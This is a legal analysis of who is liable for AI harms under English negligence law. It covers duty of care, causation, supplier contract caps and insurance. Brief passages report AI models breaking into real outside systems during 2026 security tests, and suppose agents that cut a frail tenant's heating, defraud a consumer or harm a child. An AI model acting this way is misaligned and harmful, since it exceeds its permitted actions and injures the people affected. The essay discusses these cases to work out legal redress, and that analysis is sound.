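In March 2026 the Law Gazette reported that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, had welcomed the project but said it should be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. He also wanted clearer guidance on how professional standards change when practitioners use AI.

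A legal statement can meet only part of that request. The taskforce can explain what a claimant has to prove, which may save her lawyers some research, but only a court or Parliament can reduce that burden. The EU directive, since dropped, would have reduced it by letting judges presume, in some cases, that a developer's or user's fault had caused the AI system's output.

The Law Commission warned in a discussion paper on 31 July 2025 of situations in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm that an AI system causes, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. A natural person is a human being and a legal person is usually a company, so an injured person may have nobody to sue. The taskforce accepts that such cases exist.

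The Law Commission raised the idea of giving some AI systems legal personality as one possible answer, so that a victim could sue the system itself. It made no proposals and called the idea "perhaps radical", according to Legal Futures. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Commission thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that people should consider discussing it now in case much more advanced ones arrived soon.

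Legal personality would do little for victims unless the AI system also had money. A company is worth suing because it can own property and buy insurance, and Parliament would have to make sure that an AI system had assets or insurance too. The change could also leave some victims worse off. The Law Commission listed as a possible advantage that personality might encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. If a delivery company could make each of its robots a separate legal person with £1,000 in the bank, a pedestrian with a broken hip might have to sue the robot, whereas today she can sue the company. If Parliament had to require insurance anyway, it could require the delivery company to buy it.

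### Parliament's human rights committee

The broadest criticism came after the final text of the legal statement. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, had been investigating AI since July 2025. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and said that people would suffer harm and be unable to get redress.

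The committee also said that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This is an old idea in the economics of law, which Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a recruitment model marks down applicants with gaps in their employment and so rejects many women who have taken time off to have children. The developer can test the model on a million CVs, but a restaurant hiring six waiters can't. If the restaurant always pays the compensation for discrimination, the developer has less reason to fix the model.

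Sometimes, though, the deployer is better placed than the developer to know about a risk. If a developer tested a tool only on adults and a hospital uses it on children, the hospital is the one that knows how the tool is being used. The committee allowed for this by recommending duties that vary with a company's role and the seriousness of the risk.

The committee's main proposal was an AI Bill. UK law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The Bill would require everyone in the supply chain, including developers, to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point for these duties. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and some uses would be illegal. A new regulator could punish companies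 that broke the rules. The report contains 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

These measures are mostly meant to prevent harm and wouldn't automatically help an injured person. When a company breaks a duty imposed by Parliament, the victim can claim damages for the breach only if Parliament intended to allow it, so much would depend on how the Bill was drafted. If it gave her no such right, she could still use the breach as evidence that the company had been negligent.

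The committee's transparency proposals might help her more. The committee wants organisations to disclose their use of AI systems that can significantly affect people. It found that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them, and someone who doesn't know that a program rejected her job application is unlikely to sue over it.

Many of the committee's examples, such as the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places and sexualised deepfakes, fall outside the taskforce's statement. A finding that the law on those subjects is patchy doesn't show that the taskforce was wrong about negligence.

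The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, but none had appeared by then, according to the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the campaign group Open Rights Group posted on 1 December. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

The clearest sign of the government's view came in February, when Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, spoke to the committee. His starting point was that existing legislation treats AI no differently from older statistical methods on liability, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. The government had sounded less sure in 2024. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* reports that a government review's early findings were that gaps in the law made it hard to hold AI developers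 to account, and that business users might be taking on risks they didn't fully understand.

Pressure for a fuller answer has grown since the deadline. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee suggested that Parliament might need to give AI developers a legal duty to prevent harm. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. None of them concerns compensation, judging by the transcript made available in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

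### The small firm in the middle

To illustrate the complaint about passing on liability, suppose a firm of five people looks after greenhouses for flower growers and uses an AI system to control the heating. It promises one grower in writing that the temperature will never fall below 12°C. One night in January the system turns the heating off, and £240,000 worth of orchids die. The firm has broken its promise, so it owes the grower £240,000 however careful it was.

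The firm's supplier promised only to take reasonable care, and capped its liability at a year's fees of £9,000. Even if the firm proves that the supplier was careless, the firm must pay the other £231,000 itself. The supplier may recover nothing from the developer of the underlying model, who does not promise accuracy in its terms.

If the firm has £60,000 in the bank and no insurance for this kind of loss, it will go out of business. The grower will receive at most £69,000, and less if the firm has other creditors. Even with the strongest possible claim, he will be at least £171,000 short.

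A better-advised firm would have capped its liability under its own promise at £9,000, but the grower would then have borne more of the loss. A clinic couldn't cap its liability to a patient it had negligently injured, though its supplier may still try to cap what it pays the clinic.

The taskforce answers that the parties are free to allocate risk as they like. Whittaker remarks that how they negotiate this in practice is a different issue, and refers readers to *Risky Business*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute. In earlier work on supply chains, the institute observed that some companies that deal directly with customers, perhaps small British ones, may lack power, access or capability, and that regulation has to take account of this.

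Lawyers' accounts of the contracts support that. AI suppliers frequently limit their liability to a fraction of the fees, according to Kingsley Napley (2026), which would make the greenhouse firm's cap generous. Trowers & Hamlins warns that small businesses may lack the bargaining power to get their own terms. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), many businesses use AI agents under contracts written for passive, predictable software, which often leave the customer with the risk of what an agent does.

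Law firms sell advice on these clauses, so they have a reason to stress the danger, and "frequently" is imprecise. But the Future of Life Institute (2023), a campaign group that doesn't sell such advice, examined the terms of major developers of general-purpose AI and found that the developers gave businesses building on their models no legally enforceable assurances about quality, reliability or accuracy. The terms may have changed in the three years since.

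The greenhouse firm could argue that its supplier's cap was unreasonable, as St Albans council did successfully in 1996. The council could afford to sue and to defend its win when the supplier appealed. The greenhouse firm already owes £240,000 and probably can't, and if Californian law governs its contract, it may not be able to use the English rules at all.

### What insurers fear

Insurance would solve much of this, because the greenhouse firm would pay a premium and the insurer would pay the grower. But Clyde & Co reports that AI is awkward to insure, because a defect in one widely used model can affect thousands of users at once.

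Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small firms, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing a £200,000 loss. If the firms use different systems that fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing £2 million, which it can cover by charging each firm a little over £200. Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of a fault that hits all of them. The average cost is still £2 million a year, but if the fault occurs, the insurer owes £2 billion at once. Few insurers could pay that, and the rest would have to limit their cover or exclude AI.

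Insurers call this accumulation risk. Hurricanes also create it, but insurers know which houses are on the coast. Clyde & Co points out that an AI defect may stay hidden until losses have appeared in many places, so an insurer may not know how much it stands to lose.

Insurers also have to decide whether many claims with a common origin count as one event or several. Suppose 400 customers each claim £50,000 from the same supplier, a total of £20 million. The supplier's policy pays up to £5 million per event after the supplier has paid the first £10,000. If the fault is one event, the insurer pays £5 million. If each customer's loss is a separate event, it pays £40,000 on each, or £16 million. If the supplier had instead agreed to pay the first £50,000 of each event, the insurer would pay nothing for 400 separate events but still £5 million for one.

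The answer depends on the wording of the policy. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), for example, the House of Lords held that a policy grouping losses by originating cause can combine more losses than one grouping them by event. The customers have no say in that wording, but if the insurer pays only £5 million and the supplier has no other money, they will get a quarter of what the supplier owes them.

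### What the law is and what it should be

Very little of this shows that the taskforce misread the law. Someone could agree with every line of the statement and still support the human rights committee's Bill. If an AI tool missed a patient's tumour even though the hospital and the developer had both taken reasonable care, the taskforce would expect her negligence claim to fail. The Law Commission would expect the same result, though it would call it a liability gap. It is for Parliament to decide whether she should be compensated, and by whom.

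The personal injury lawyers called the taskforce's draft misleading about how AI would affect product liability claims, and they weren't confident that judges would relax the rules on causation. A court could settle both of these disagreements about the law, but not the lawyers' complaint about funding, because a claim that no firm will take on never reaches a judge.

Other criticism mixes the two kinds of disagreement. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute published a study on 1 December 2025, based on legal analysis by the law firm AWO. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes the study's conclusion that the law of England and Wales "provides insufficient protection" against the harms that advanced AI assistants are likely to cause. Whether someone agrees with that conclusion depends both on which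 claims they think would fail under the law as it stands and on which they think ought to succeed.

The same is true of the taskforce's conclusion, quoted by Legal IT Insider, that "providing remedies for AI harms does not require a new liability regime". Whether a new regime is required depends partly on how many injured people can acceptably go without compensation, a question the taskforce didn't set out to answer.

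## When the developer of an AI system is liable

Whether injured people get compensation depends partly on how far up the supply chain they can sue. A radiologist and her hospital owe the patient a duty of care. It is less clear whether the firm that built the scan-reading tool also owes the patient one, and less clear still whether the company that trained the underlying model does. This matters most to people who have no hospital to sue, or whose nearest defendant has run out of money.

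### How a court decides whether a duty exists

Some duties of care are long settled, such as those that drivers owe to pedestrians and employers owe to their staff. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by and fell on top of her. The Supreme Court held that they owed her a duty. It needed no new rule, because the law has long required people to avoid injuring passers-by through careless acts.

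If no earlier decision settles the point, the judge reasons by analogy and weighs three things set out in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990): whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, whether the two sides were closely enough connected ("proximity"), and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Caparo had bought shares in a company whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million. It said the company had actually lost more than £400,000, and it sued the auditors who had approved the accounts. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, partly because strangers might rely on published accounts for purposes the auditors had no particular reason to expect.

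The law also treats causing harm very differently from failing to prevent it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police put out a warning sign after a car skidded on black ice, then took the sign away and left. Another driver soon lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing him. The court held that the police owed him no duty, because they had only failed to protect him from the danger and had not made it worse.

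A developer that releases a faulty tool has made matters worse, but one that doesn't stop a criminal from using a sound tool looks more like the police in *Tindall*, and a claimant will need an exception to the rule. 39 Essex Chambers' *Tindall and Another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) lists three exceptions: the defendant had special control over the source of the danger, stopped somebody else from dealing with it, or assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant. All three could easily arise with software, because often only the developer can change the code.

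### The scan-reading tool

According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrow application, such as the radiologist's tool, may owe a duty of care if it knew or should have known that the tool's output was likely to contain errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect and that were likely to cause harm.

The second condition has a long history. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, Lord Atkin limited the manufacturer's duty to products that nobody would have a reasonable chance to examine before they reached the consumer. The ginger beer bottle in that case was opaque, so neither the café owner nor the customer could have seen the snail inside. A radiologist is supposed to examine what the tool produces before it affects the patient. The developer can reasonably leave it to her to catch the tool's mistakes, unless she can't spot them and her examination therefore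 doesn't protect the patient.

Suppose the developer tests its tool on 10,000 scans and finds 60 mistakes. In 45, the tool marked a rib or a blood vessel as a tumour, which any radiologist would notice. In the other 15, it cleared a scan that contained a faint tumour. The developer shows those 15 scans to experienced radiologists together with the tool's answers, and they agree with the tool on 12. The developer now knows everything on the taskforce's list. If it hadn't run the second test but a competent developer would have, it should have known, and the result is probably the same.

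A judge could also draw on *Perrett v Collins* (1998), in which an inspector certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly and a passenger was hurt when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty even though somebody else had built the plane. The developer would reply that the inspector made the final decision on whether the plane could fly, whereas the radiologist makes the final decision on the scan. That distinction is fair in principle, but it is weaker if the hospital bought the tool so that each radiologist could read twice as many scans.

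A developer that owes a patient a duty of care is liable only if it breached that duty. It may well have taken reasonable care if it told hospitals that its tool could miss faint tumours, trained their staff to look for them and made the tool flag any scan on which it was unsure, even if the tool still missed one patient's tumour. The patient would also have to satisfy the but-for test by showing that she would not have suffered the harm without the breach.

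The argument is much stronger for physical injury than for financial loss. Suppose the same firm sold a tool that reads commercial leases, and the tool missed a deadline, costing a solicitor's client £300,000. The three conditions might all be met. But because the client's loss is purely economic, he would normally have to show that the developer had assumed responsibility towards him, and he may never have heard of the developer.

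### Models with too many uses to foresee

According to Whittaker, the taskforce thinks foundation model developers are, in most circumstances, unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of their general-purpose models. "Insufficiently tested" presumably refers to testing by businesses further down the supply chain, which know what they want the model to do.

The firm that used AI to heat greenhouses relied on a general-purpose model that other people use to write wedding speeches, translate contracts and check computer code. The model's developer can't test it for all of these uses, and can hardly be expected to have considered heating a greenhouse of orchids. *Caparo* supports the same conclusion, since a model that anyone can use for any purpose resembles published accounts that anyone can read. If the developer owed a duty to everyone whom any of those uses might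 affect, it could face claims of unlimited size from people it couldn't identify.

Part of this conclusion applies to any manufacturer, because nobody is liable in negligence for unforeseeable harm. It leaves open whether a developer is liable when the use was foreseeable, and the developer will often have created evidence of foreseeability itself. A developer that advertises its model to hospitals, or publishes the model's scores on a test of medical knowledge, can't easily argue that medical use was unforeseeable.

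A ban on medical use in the developer's terms helps the patient by showing that the developer foresaw the use, but it also helps the developer because it is a precaution. A court would probably give this precaution more weight if the developer enforced the ban than if thousands of clinics ignored it and the developer kept charging them.

Claimants can also describe the risk more generally. The developer may never have thought about orchids, but it presumably knows that its model sometimes presents made-up numbers as fact, which can cause harm in a greenhouse or a pharmacy. I therefore suspect that many claims against foundation model developers will fail for lack of proximity, or because the loss is purely financial, rather than because the harm was unforeseeable. The taskforce's "unlikely" should not be read as ruling out a claim by a patient who was physically injured by a fault the developer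 knew about, in a use it encouraged.

### Safety updates and the Tulip Trading case

A developer may take on a duty of care through what it does after the sale. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks an application developer, or anyone else in the supply chain, is more likely to have assumed such a duty if it has previously sent out updates to address risks of harm.

Ordinary negligence law offers some support for this. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after it accepted an emergency call for a woman having an asthma attack and the ambulance arrived late without good reason. Her doctor said she would have arranged other transport to the hospital had she known about the delay. A hospital that receives a fix whenever the developer finds a fault may similarly stop keeping its own record of the tool's mistakes, and be worse off if the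 fixes stop without notice.

The taskforce, however, cites the Court of Appeal's decision in *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors* (2023). Tulip had lost its private keys, the secret codes needed to move its bitcoin, and wanted the software's developers to write a patch that would restore its control of the coins.

Lord Justice Birss assumed that Tulip could prove its facts. On those facts, only the developers had the passwords needed to change the official code, so an owner who found a bug and wrote the fix couldn't install it without their help. Owners had therefore arguably placed their property in the developers' care. The developers also used this power, and their role included actively updating the code. From this he thought it arguable first that they must not change the software for their own benefit at the owners' expense, then that they must fix bugs people reported to them, and finally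 that they must recover Tulip's coins once a court had confirmed who owned them.

The decision is weak authority for a duty of care based on updates, because Birss decided only that the claim was arguable. The developers disputed the facts, saying they belonged to a large and shifting group and that the people running the network could refuse their changes. Tulip's main claim also concerned a fiduciary duty of "single-minded loyalty", and as Tulip argued its case, the claim in tort couldn't succeed without that duty. A company that sells scan-reading software doesn't owe patients that duty.

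Tulip dropped the case before trial in April 2024, according to Freshfields' *Self proclaimed creator of bitcoin found to have lied by English court*. The title refers to Craig Wright, who is associated with Tulip.

*Tulip* is more informative about how a judge might approach new technology. Birss accepted that courts often extend the law in small steps, but thought the common law shouldn't stop developing when the facts change by more than a small step. A claimant suing a model developer will quote that passage.

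A developer may not avoid liability by withholding updates, according to A&O Shearman. The firm acknowledges that the taskforce's view could discourage fixes, since fixing one danger might make a developer responsible for the next. But it says a court may find a duty anyway, in which case failing to send the update could be a breach. Leaving the fault in place also makes it more likely that somebody will get hurt and sue.

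The reply is persuasive for the scan-reading tool, whose developer probably owes patients a duty already, so silence gains it nothing and exposes it to more claims. The reply is weaker for a volunteer who gives away a program and would otherwise owe its users nothing, because one helpful update might leave him with a responsibility he never wanted. He could reduce that risk by saying clearly what he will maintain and until when, and a sensible judge would be reluctant to treat a single voluntary update as creating an indefinite duty to maintain the program.

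### Knives, ships and criminals

The taskforce compares the developer of an AI system that a criminal misuses to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some people will use its knives to hurt others, but it generally isn't liable when they do. Freshfields explains that the criminal's independent decision is likely to be an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two exceptions from the statement. A developer or deployer might be liable if it had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to do so when it should have, or if the AI was "obviously dangerous". The circumstances would have to be more extreme for more general-purpose systems.

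A fraudster might use an AI program to clone a young man's voice and persuade his grandmother to send £8,000. If the program also records audiobooks and helps people who have lost their speech, its developer looks like the knife maker. The comparison fails if the developer advertised the program as a way to fool banks' telephone security. Even then, the grandmother would also have to overcome the rule on economic loss, because she has lost only money.

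Older cases show how much the type of object matters. A gun calls for much greater care than a bus about who gets hold of it. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it into a cyclist and killed her. The company wasn't liable. In *Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell* (2004), a police force gave an unsuitable officer access to a gun, and he shot a tourist in a bar. The force was liable for entrusting him with the gun.

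The taskforce also considers it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing the harm that misuse could cause. It expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman cites a shipping case as a sign that English courts will at least consider the argument.

The Court of Appeal's 2021 decision in *Hamida Begum (on behalf of MD Khalil Mollah) v Maran (UK) Ltd* concerned Khalil Mollah, who fell to his death in 2018 while taking apart an oil tanker on a beach in Bangladesh. Workers there broke up ships by hand, without cranes, scaffolding or harnesses. His widow sued Maran (UK), the English company that had arranged the tanker's sale. She said the price, more than $16 million, was so high that Maran must have known the ship would go to Bangladesh and not to a safer yard. Of the 11 million tonnes of oil tankers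 broken up in 2018, Chinese and Turkish yards handled only 80,000.

Her lawyers argued first that the tanker was a dangerous product, like the ginger beer, and second that Maran had created a danger that injured her husband through the shipyard's conduct. The court allowed both arguments to go forward. Lord Justice Coulson said the alleged duty faced "formidable hurdles" but wasn't fanciful, according to *Bangladesh Shipbreaking* (2021) by Leigh Day, the widow's solicitors. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the court put the second argument at the "edge" of the developing case law.

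Like *Tulip*, *Begum* shows only that a claim was arguable. The widow also faced a one-year time limit under Bangladeshi law, and the court sent part of that question back to the High Court. But an arguable claim can still be worth money, because the defendant may settle. Heppinstall (2021), in *Court of Appeal refuses to strike out novel foreign ship breaking yard*, observes that Maran might have to settle to avoid the cost of a trial, which it probably couldn't recover from the widow even if it won. An AI developer could face the same pressure to settle.

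On the facts alleged in *Begum v Maran*, Maran knew where the ship was going and how dangerous the work there was. The developer of a popular chatbot knows that a few of its millions of users are criminals, but not which ones. *Begum* would help a claimant much more against a developer that kept selling access to a customer it knew was running a fraud.

A&O Shearman doubts that the knife analogy is strong enough, because a powerful model could cause far more serious and widespread harm than a knife. The firm cites security agencies' warnings that new models could greatly increase the threat of cyberattacks. It still expects liability to be rare, because English courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an indeterminate group of people, and most established model providers have extensive safeguards that may show they took reasonable care.

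The scale of the possible harm affects how much care the law requires. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), an employer was liable for failing to give goggles to a mechanic who had only one good eye, because an accident could blind him completely. On the same principle, a developer whose model could help someone shut down a power station should take more precautions than one whose model could do little harm. But a claimant can only rely on this principle after establishing that the developer owed them a duty of care.

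Control may be a better answer to the knife analogy than scale. A knife maker has no control over how a knife is used after it is sold. A company that runs a model on its own computers can often monitor what customers ask for, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, which brings it closer to the taskforce's exception for those with the power to prevent misuse. A developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves has much less control afterwards, so its important decisions come before release.

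### When the system acts on its own

The taskforce is firmer about liability when no criminal is involved. It considers a developer, a deployer or both "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much will depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* is more cautious, saying that developers and deployers "could be liable".

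After reading the January draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers feared the opposite result, that a court might treat behaviour a system had learned for itself as a new kind of intervening act. That would break the link between the developer's decisions and the harm, leaving the injured person with nobody to sue. The association asked the taskforce to say that some oversight mechanism would be needed if courts took that view.

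The final text largely answers whether an AI system's autonomous acts break the chain of causation between its developer and the harm. A developer that sells a system for its ability to act autonomously has little basis for objecting when it does. Freshfields notes in its summary that autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions than a storm or a flood is. However, there may be no person behind those acts whom the law can hold responsible, which seems a good reason not to let them break the chain.

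The taskforce's "highly likely" prediction still helps claimants less than it appears to. Freshfields and Whittaker both report it as part of the taskforce's discussion of causation. On that reading, it mainly means that a defendant who is otherwise liable won't escape liability because the machine acted independently. The claimant still has to establish a duty and a failure to take care, and the taskforce doesn't say whether she should expect to succeed against the developer, the deployer or both.

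The exception for unforeseeable acts depends on how a judge describes what happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the worker lost.

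The same argument could arise over an AI agent. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to reduce the energy bill for a block of flats, and in January it turns off the heating in the home of a frail tenant, who ends up in hospital. The developer might say that nobody could have predicted this sequence of commands. The tenant would say that only the kind of act had to be predictable, and that an agent told to save money might well cut something people need. The tenant has the better argument, especially if the developer's own tests had shown similar behaviour.

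In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The companies were reporting incidents and did not admit liability, so any legal consequence has to be inferred. But if an agent later breaks into a stranger's computer, its developer will struggle to persuade a judge that the break-in was unforeseeable.

The date of the accident would matter. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after an anaesthetic became contaminated through cracks too small to see. Doctors didn't know of that danger at the time of the operations in 1947, and Lord Justice Denning refused to judge them with "1954 spectacles". A developer sued over an accident from before the disclosures could make a similar argument, unless its own researchers already knew of the risk.

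The developer could also argue that a security test is a special case because testers ask a model to find ways into computers, whereas a customer may only have asked it to book a train. That argument has some force, but less if the customer's agent has the same skills and an open connection to the internet. The owner of a computer the agent broke into would still have to prove carelessness, and overcome the rule on economic loss if the break-in cost it only money.

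Harder cases will involve several agents. If one company's agent negotiates with a supplier's, and a third agent arranges delivery, their combined behaviour may surprise all three developers even though each tested its own product properly. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce recognises this unpredictability. The concession about tort law needing to develop applies most strongly to these cases. As a system becomes more autonomous, it is easier to say that its developer should have expected surprises, but harder to identify what the developer did wrong.

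### An American defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School, offers the taskforce some support in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models against scholars who prefer stricter rules. He is writing about American law, so his article is useful for its reasoning but is not authority in an English court.

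Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence is that foundation models have so many uses. Negligence requires reasonable care in any activity, so it can cover a model used only within a company, one stolen because of poor security, and one that anybody can download. Rules designed for products on sale may not cover some of these cases. Under negligence, a court can also consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer and customers. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would make developers hold back useful abilities, because they would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

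He qualifies his defence, however, by describing a "remedial black-hole problem", in which careless developers escape liability because the law recognises no duty. In one of his examples, a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. In another, a model has sexualised conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. He thinks negligence claims would fail in both cases because American law protects people against financial loss and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

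English law has similar restrictions, so the taskforce faces this problem too. The consumer might have a claim against the business that used the sales agent, but a claim against the agent's developer would face the same obstacle as the claim over the missed lease deadline. Treating the agent's conduct as foreseeable wouldn't help, because the developer's duty to the consumer would still be missing.

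Ramakrishnan wants courts to borrow from the law on deliberate wrongs, so that developers would have to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This is attractive because it gives judges a familiar list of serious wrongs without pretending that software has intentions. But it would be a large step for an English court, probably larger than the taskforce has in mind when it talks about working by analogy.

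He also thinks that a plaintiff should sometimes be able to reach a jury without separate evidence of what the developer did wrong. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, for example, the jury could infer carelessness from the conversation itself. English judges, who decide negligence claims without a jury, can already draw a similar inference. In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a man outside a warehouse, and the court held that the accident was itself some evidence of negligence. A developer would answer that bags rarely fall on people when warehouse staff are careful, whereas AI models sometimes fail even when their developers are careful. The inference is therefore most persuasive for the extreme failures Ramakrishnan describes.

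He doesn't think better liability rules would be enough. The prospect of being sued can discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing them, although the public depends heavily on developers to do both. He therefore wants regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers look for dangers and deal with them. The 2026 disclosures illustrate how liability can discourage developers. A company that reports a break-in gives future claimants evidence that the next one was foreseeable. If it had never looked, it could still say it didn't know, and the claimant would have to prove that it should have known.

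## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

A patient who shows that a developer owed her a duty of care and breached it must also prove that the breach caused her harm. Under the but-for test, the judge compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. Stewarts' *Causation* (2021) illustrates this with *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969). A man with stomach pains and sickness went to a hospital, which carelessly sent him home. He died later that day of arsenic poisoning. His widow's claim failed because he would have died even if the hospital had treated him promptly.

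Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the judge decides on the balance of probabilities and treats anything more than 50% likely as certain. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy fell from a tree and a hospital took five days to spot his hip injury. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of his damages for the disability. The House of Lords gave him nothing for it, though he would have received the full amount if his chance had been 51%.

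### Sixty missed tumours

In a hypothetical example, a developer carelessly tests a scan-reading tool, which then misses tumours in 60 of 100 patients who have them. A properly tested tool would have missed 40 of those 60 and caught the other 20. One of the 60 sues. If the judge knows nothing else about her, the chance that proper testing would have caught her tumour is 20 in 60, so she loses. The other 59 would lose for the same reason, even though the developer's carelessness caused 20 of the missed tumours.

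If the properly tested tool would have missed only 20, her chance is 40 in 60 and she wins. All 60 would win on the same reasoning, including the 20 whom that tool would also have missed.

| Patients a properly tested tool would have missed | Of the 60, how many it would have caught | Chance for each of the 60 | But-for test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 20 | 33% | Fails |
| 30 | 30 | 50% | Fails |
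| 20 | 40 | 67% | Succeeds |

Lawyers sometimes express this point in terms of risk. If the careless tool misses a share *c* of tumours, and the careful one would have missed a share *p* that the careless tool also misses, the chance that carelessness caused a given miss is (*c* − *p*) ÷ *c*. This is more than half only if *c* is more than double *p*. According to St John's Chambers' *Breach of duty and causation* (2018), a claimant whose injury can't be divided between causes may have to show that the defendant at least doubled her risk, though lawyers disagree about this.

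The example assumes that the better tool would have caught every tumour the careless one did, but a software change that finds new tumours may miss some that were found before. Suppose the properly tested tool still misses 40 patients, but the careless tool found the tumours in 15 of them. The better tool then misses only 25 of the 60 patients the careless tool missed, and catches the other 35. The chance that it would have caught the claimant's tumour is now 58%, so she wins, even though the overall error rates are the same as before. Comparing the error rates therefore isn't enough, and someone has to compare the tools scan by scan. Judges are also wary of bare statistics, as several members of the Supreme Court made clear in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011).

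The claimant must also show that finding the tumour would probably have changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two because he probably wouldn't have survived that long even without the delay.

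A judge generally decides each step in the chain of causation separately, which can help a claimant. If there is a 67% chance that a better tool would have found the tumour and a 60% chance that earlier treatment would have worked, the patient has proved both, even though the chance of both happening is only 40%.

### Running her scan again

The group figures matter much less if an expert can test the patient's own scan. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects that simulations comparing different inputs or guardrails will help prove causation. Mills & Reeve describes experts varying the prompts to see how a system reached its output.

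In the version where the patient starts with a 33% chance, her expert could correct the fault that proper testing would have revealed and run her scan through the corrected tool. If it marks the tumour, she is almost certainly one of the 20 and can win. In the version where she starts at 67%, the developer's expert might do the same and find that the corrected tool still misses her tumour. She would then probably lose. If the corrected tool's answers vary from run to run, the expert can run it on her scan 200 times. If it marks the tumour in 130 of those runs, there is a 65% chance that it would have caught her tumour.

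None of this requires anyone to explain why the tool missed the tumour. The Law Commission discusses causation and opacity under separate headings in *AI and the Law* (2025), and an opaque system can be quite easy to test. In one respect it is easier to test than a radiologist, who cannot return to the original conditions and read the scan as if for the first time.

The properly tested tool never existed, so the experts have to agree on what it would have been like. This may be simple. For example, the tool might flag scans that score above 0.8, when proper testing would have led the developer to set the threshold at 0.6. If the log shows that the patient's scan scored 0.7, the properly tested tool would have flagged it, which nearly settles the case. But if the developer should have included scans from older machines in the training data, someone has to retrain the model. Two training runs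 on the same data can produce slightly different models, which are most likely to give different results on faint tumours. The judge could end up with two expensive reconstructions and no obvious way to choose between them.

### Getting hold of the software

A claimant also needs access to the system. If the fridge in the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' example catches fire after a software update, the householder probably can't examine the software. The association asked how she could find a defect in something she couldn't see. If she had plugged the fridge into an extension lead, she would also have to show that the lead hadn't started the fire.

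English procedure helps the claimant somewhat because, once a claim has begun, each side normally has to disclose documents that damage its own case as well as those that support it. Documents include anything that records information, such as test results and logs. A judge can order disclosure before the claim begins if that would help the parties settle it fairly or save costs, but generally only against a likely defendant. A patient who plans to sue only her hospital will therefore usually have to start the claim before she can get the developer's records.

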